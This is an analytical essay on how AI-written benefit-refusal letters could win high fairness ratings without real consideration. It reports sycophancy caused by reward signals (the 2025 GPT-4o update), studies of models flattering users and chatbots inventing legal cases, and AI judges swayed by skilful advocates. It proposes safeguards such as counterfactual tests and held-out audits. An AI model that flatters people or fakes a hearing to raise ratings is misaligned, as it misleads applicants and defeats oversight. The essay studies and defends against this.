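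The 1990 experiment on late voice showed such a mismatch, because students who spoke after the decision felt they had more control than students who never spoke. Lind and colleagues warned that the effect would be even more likely when a decision-maker actively hides that people's input makes no difference. A model that writes convincing letters could hide this from every applicant at once.

### When voice backfires

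People who suspect a sham can react badly. When people who had a say end up more dissatisfied than people who had none, psychologists call it the "frustration effect". Folger and colleagues reported an early example in a 1979 study of unfair pay. Among participants who learned that a peer also thought the pay unfair, those who had been able to voice an opinion were more discontented than those who had not.

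The effect does not always appear. *Elaborating Procedural Fairness* (Folger, Cropanzano and colleagues, 1996) reviewed conflicting findings about whether voice makes a procedure seem fairer. Speaking without being able to change the decision didn't frustrate the students in the late voice experiment, perhaps because the experimenter had told them it was final. People may resent being misled more than having no influence.

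Real cases also suggest that a chance to speak isn't always enough. In *What Fairness Means to Crime Victims*, Wemmers and Cyr interviewed victims who had been invited to meet the offender through a mediation programme, and concluded that the victims wanted more than a chance to express themselves.

The frustration effect gives offices a practical reason not to fake a hearing, but only if applicants are likely to find out. Defenders of perception scores can reply that people are good at noticing insincerity, so a system could not earn high ratings for long without treating people properly.

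People can often tell whether a human official is listening, because officials' attention visibly wanders. MacCoun mentions a Los Angeles city council whose members ignored a lawyer's presentation so openly that a court ruled against them, holding that citizens have a right to courteous treatment. Language models don't show inattention in this way. Referring to the details of a submission is one of the best signs that a person was listening, but it is weak evidence that a model was, because a model can refer to every detail even if the submission had no effect on its decision.

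People notice crude flattery once they have seen enough of it, but an applicant for a benefit usually gets only one letter and has no others to compare it with.

### A reward signal from users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too much. The model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

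OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI made several changes at once and doesn't report testing the model without the new signal, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the problem the ratings caused.

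Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

The episode gives some support to the view that people detect insincerity, since OpenAI saw within two days that something was wrong. But OpenAI had an enormous number of conversations to learn from, and its earlier, smaller trial had suggested the opposite. A benefit office that relied on a satisfaction survey would be in the same position as OpenAI before the release.

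### People rate flattering advice more highly

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common sycophancy is and how it affects people. They first tested 11 models on requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. On average, the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. The tests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

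The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had blamed the person who posted about it, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat each person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

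These are the differences between the two groups in the live conversations, with each answer on a seven-point scale except trust, which ran from 0 to 7:

| What participants reported | Sycophantic model compared with critical model |
|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −0.49 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.46 |
| Trust in the model's ability | +0.43 |
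| Trust in the model's integrity | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.61 |

The difference in quality ratings is modest. Its confidence interval implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so a random participant with the sycophantic model would give a higher rating than a random participant from the other group about 59% of the time. But a reward model trained on many such ratings would learn that slight preference, and further training would push every reply in the same direction.

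Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the critical model isn't a neutral comparison. Some participants may have rated it lower because it criticized them whatever they said. In the live study, nobody else judged who had been right in the original conflict, so participants who became more confident of being right may have had good reason. The two studies with imagined disputes don't have that weakness, although their standard is a Reddit community's opinion. They found even larger effects on how right people felt.

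Participants didn't seem to notice the flattery. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that people called the model "objective" or "fair" about equally often whether it was sycophantic or critical. In one of the later experiments, the effects on people's judgement were stronger among those who thought the adviser was objective. Asking people whether a system seemed neutral may therefore be an unreliable way to measure its neutrality.

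Whether a reply was warm and friendly or machine-like made no significant difference to how far it swayed people. Telling participants that an AI had written a reply lowered their ratings of it but didn't make them less susceptible to it. Banning stock sympathy from refusal letters, or labelling the letters as AI-written, might therefore change the scores without removing the problem.

All of this concerns advice, where a model can please people by agreeing with them. A model that writes refusals can't agree that the applicant should get the money, but it could still please her by saying that her case was unusually strong or that the official had struggled with the decision, neither of which she could check.

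### Trust without accuracy

Legal help is closer to the benefit office, because a person who relies on a bad answer can lose a home or miss a deadline. In Hagan's study, *Towards Human-Centred Standards for Legal Help AI*, people trusted a chatbot more after using it, even though its answers included invented court cases. Sargeant reports that seven of the 15 participants would have treated the answer as a starting point and checked it elsewhere. Four wanted definitive answers and sometimes used details without checking them, and two would have sent the chatbot's text to their landlord as a statement of their rights. Participants mostly ignored or resisted warnings that the tool was unsuitable for legal advice.

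Students at Stanford Law School (2024) found a similar rise in trust, from 2.3 to 3.4 out of 6, in 43 interviews about a fictional eviction. Some people who said they didn't trust the chatbot still accepted specific facts from it without question, such as how many days' notice the law required. So a low trust score doesn't mean people are being careful.

Both studies show that clear, confident answers can win people's trust when some of the content is wrong. An office that trained its system to raise trust would reward whatever produced that trust. Neither study compared good answers with bad ones, so neither can show that errors made no difference to trust. Both also used early chatbots, and current models invent fewer cases.

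### When fewer appeals are good news

A study announced in November 2026 raises the same problem for appeals. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine losing a court case in which the court had used AI. Some participants got an explanation of how the AI worked, some learned how it had reached its recommendation in their case, and the rest got no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, the press release for the study, gives the average intention to appeal on a seven-point scale:

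| Explanation | Intention to appeal |
|---|---|
| None | 5.26 |
| How the AI works | 4.46 |
| How it reached this recommendation | 4.33 |

Explanations also raised participants' confidence that the process was reliable, from 2.82 to 4.22. The researchers estimate that respect accounted for 61% to 72% of the gain in trust from explanations. This estimate comes from the same kind of mediation analysis as the one in the robot judge study, so it depends on similar assumptions.

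The researchers present the result as encouraging, and it may be, since someone who learns why she lost may see that she has no case. But the general explanation reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as the specific one, and a person can't learn from a description of how the AI works whether it made a mistake about her. At most, the description gives her a reason to think that mistakes are rare. MacCoun cites evidence that members of disadvantaged groups readily accept "placebic" explanations, which have the form of a reason without much content.

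According to Metikoš and van Domselaar, explanations exist partly to help people contest decisions. If so, a fall in appeals needs explaining. The experiment can't explain it, because it measured whether people wanted to appeal, not whether they had good grounds.

Suppose the benefit office refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and reviewers catch every mistake that is appealed. The office then changes its letters. The invented figures below compare a letter that gives the real reasons for the decision with one that only soothes people.

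| | Old letter | Real reasons | Soothing letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals by the 100 wrongly refused | 40 | 60 | 26 |
| Appeals by the 900 correctly refused | 360 | 200 | 234 |
| All appeals | 400 | 260 | 260 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 10% | 23% | 10% |
| Wrong refusals that nobody corrects | 60 | 40 | 74 |

Both new letters cut appeals by 35%. The letter that gives real reasons helps people who were wrongly refused spot the mistake, and helps the others see that an appeal would fail. The soothing letter discourages everyone equally, so more mistakes go uncorrected. An office that counted only appeals would think the two letters equally good.

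The success rate helps to tell them apart, but it can mislead. If the soothing letter put off people with weak cases even more than people with strong ones, the success rate would rise while the number of justified appeals fell. The office also needs to know about the people who didn't appeal. Sargeant points out that many legal problems never reach the formal stages at which anyone records them, so existing records won't help much. The office would have to decide afresh a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. In a sample of 200, it would expect to find about 11 mistakes with the letter that gives real reasons and 20 with the soothing one.

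Some people don't appeal because they have given up. They may think the decision was wrong but expect to lose again, or lack the time and energy to fight it. This doesn't describe the Dublin participants, whose trust rose as their intention to appeal fell. An office could tell acceptance from resignation by asking people who didn't appeal whether they thought the decision was right and what they expected an appeal to achieve.

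### Making an imitation harder to reward

The simplest safeguard is to report each perception score next to a fact about the procedure that ought to move with it:

| What people report | Fact to set beside it |
|---|---|
| "I felt heard" | How often the system made a new recommendation after comments arrived |
| "I understood the reasons" | Whether they can name the rule that decided their case |
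| "The process was neutral" | Whether changing only the applicant's name changes the result |
| "I accept the decision" | How many unappealed refusals turn out to be wrong |

If more applicants feel heard but the system reconsiders no more cases than before, the office has reason to be suspicious. Researchers have already compared people's feelings with a separate measure in experiments. Hagan compared people's trust with the quality of the answers, and Cheng and colleagues compared participants' sense of being right with the verdict of a community. An office would have to make this kind of comparison continuously, using its own logs.

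A stronger measure is to build the fact into the reward, so that a system earns credit for making people feel heard only if it considered what they wrote:

reward = felt-heard score × considered

Here "considered" is 1 if the system passes the counterfactual test and 0 if it doesn't. Since the test requires many runs on each file, the office would probably apply it to a sample of cases and give or withhold credit for a whole version of the system.

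This creates a new way to cheat, because a system could pass by giving in to any argument. The Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* describes an experiment on this weakness. The researchers had AI advocates argue opposite sides of real appeals on which the judges had disagreed, and measured how much AI judges favored particular arguments or advocates regardless of the merits. Suttle, one of the researchers, told Legal Futures that AI models in legal settings can be very persuadable. He thinks judges should be open to persuasion, but shouldn't be swayed by a skilled advocate.

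The counterfactual test can guard against this if the reworded copy keeps the applicant's argument and only makes it more eloquent. A system that then changes its decision would reward people who write well or can pay someone to write for them.

Another safeguard is to keep some measures out of training. If the office trains on applicants' ratings but not on the audit of unappealed refusals, it can use the audit to check whether the ratings still measure what they used to. This is useful because a system can improve on its training criteria while getting worse on others, as the medical model did on the physicians' criteria. The protection weakens, however, if the office also uses the audit to choose between versions of its system. Building 20 versions and keeping whichever does best on the audit is a slower way of training on it.

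Someone also has to act on the results. Testers sensed that GPT-4o was slightly off, which was a measure outside training, but OpenAI overruled them. The company has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a release over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. Those promises address the right failure, but they don't show that the remedy works.

OpenAI also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, according to its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. That should help when people eventually discover they got bad advice. It would help less with an applicant who never learns that nobody considered her comments, since she may be just as satisfied a year later.

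The office could instead tell people how it made the decision and then ask them again. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people may like sycophancy less once they can see it, much as they lose trust in a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere. At the end of their live study, the researchers told participants whether they had talked to an agreeing or a disagreeing model, but they had already collected the ratings. Asking again afterward would have shown how much of the preference for the agreeing model remained.

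People may dislike learning that an AI was involved, so a fall in ratings after disclosure wouldn't prove that the hearing was a sham. The office would need to compare applicants whose comments the system considered with those whose comments it ignored. Suppose that when applicants learn how the system works, the first group's rating falls from 4.2 to 3.9 and the second group's falls from 4.2 to 2.4. The first group's drop of 0.3 is roughly the effect of disclosure itself. The other 1.5 points of the second group's drop come from learning that nobody had listened. The office should record that number and also reopen the second group's cases.
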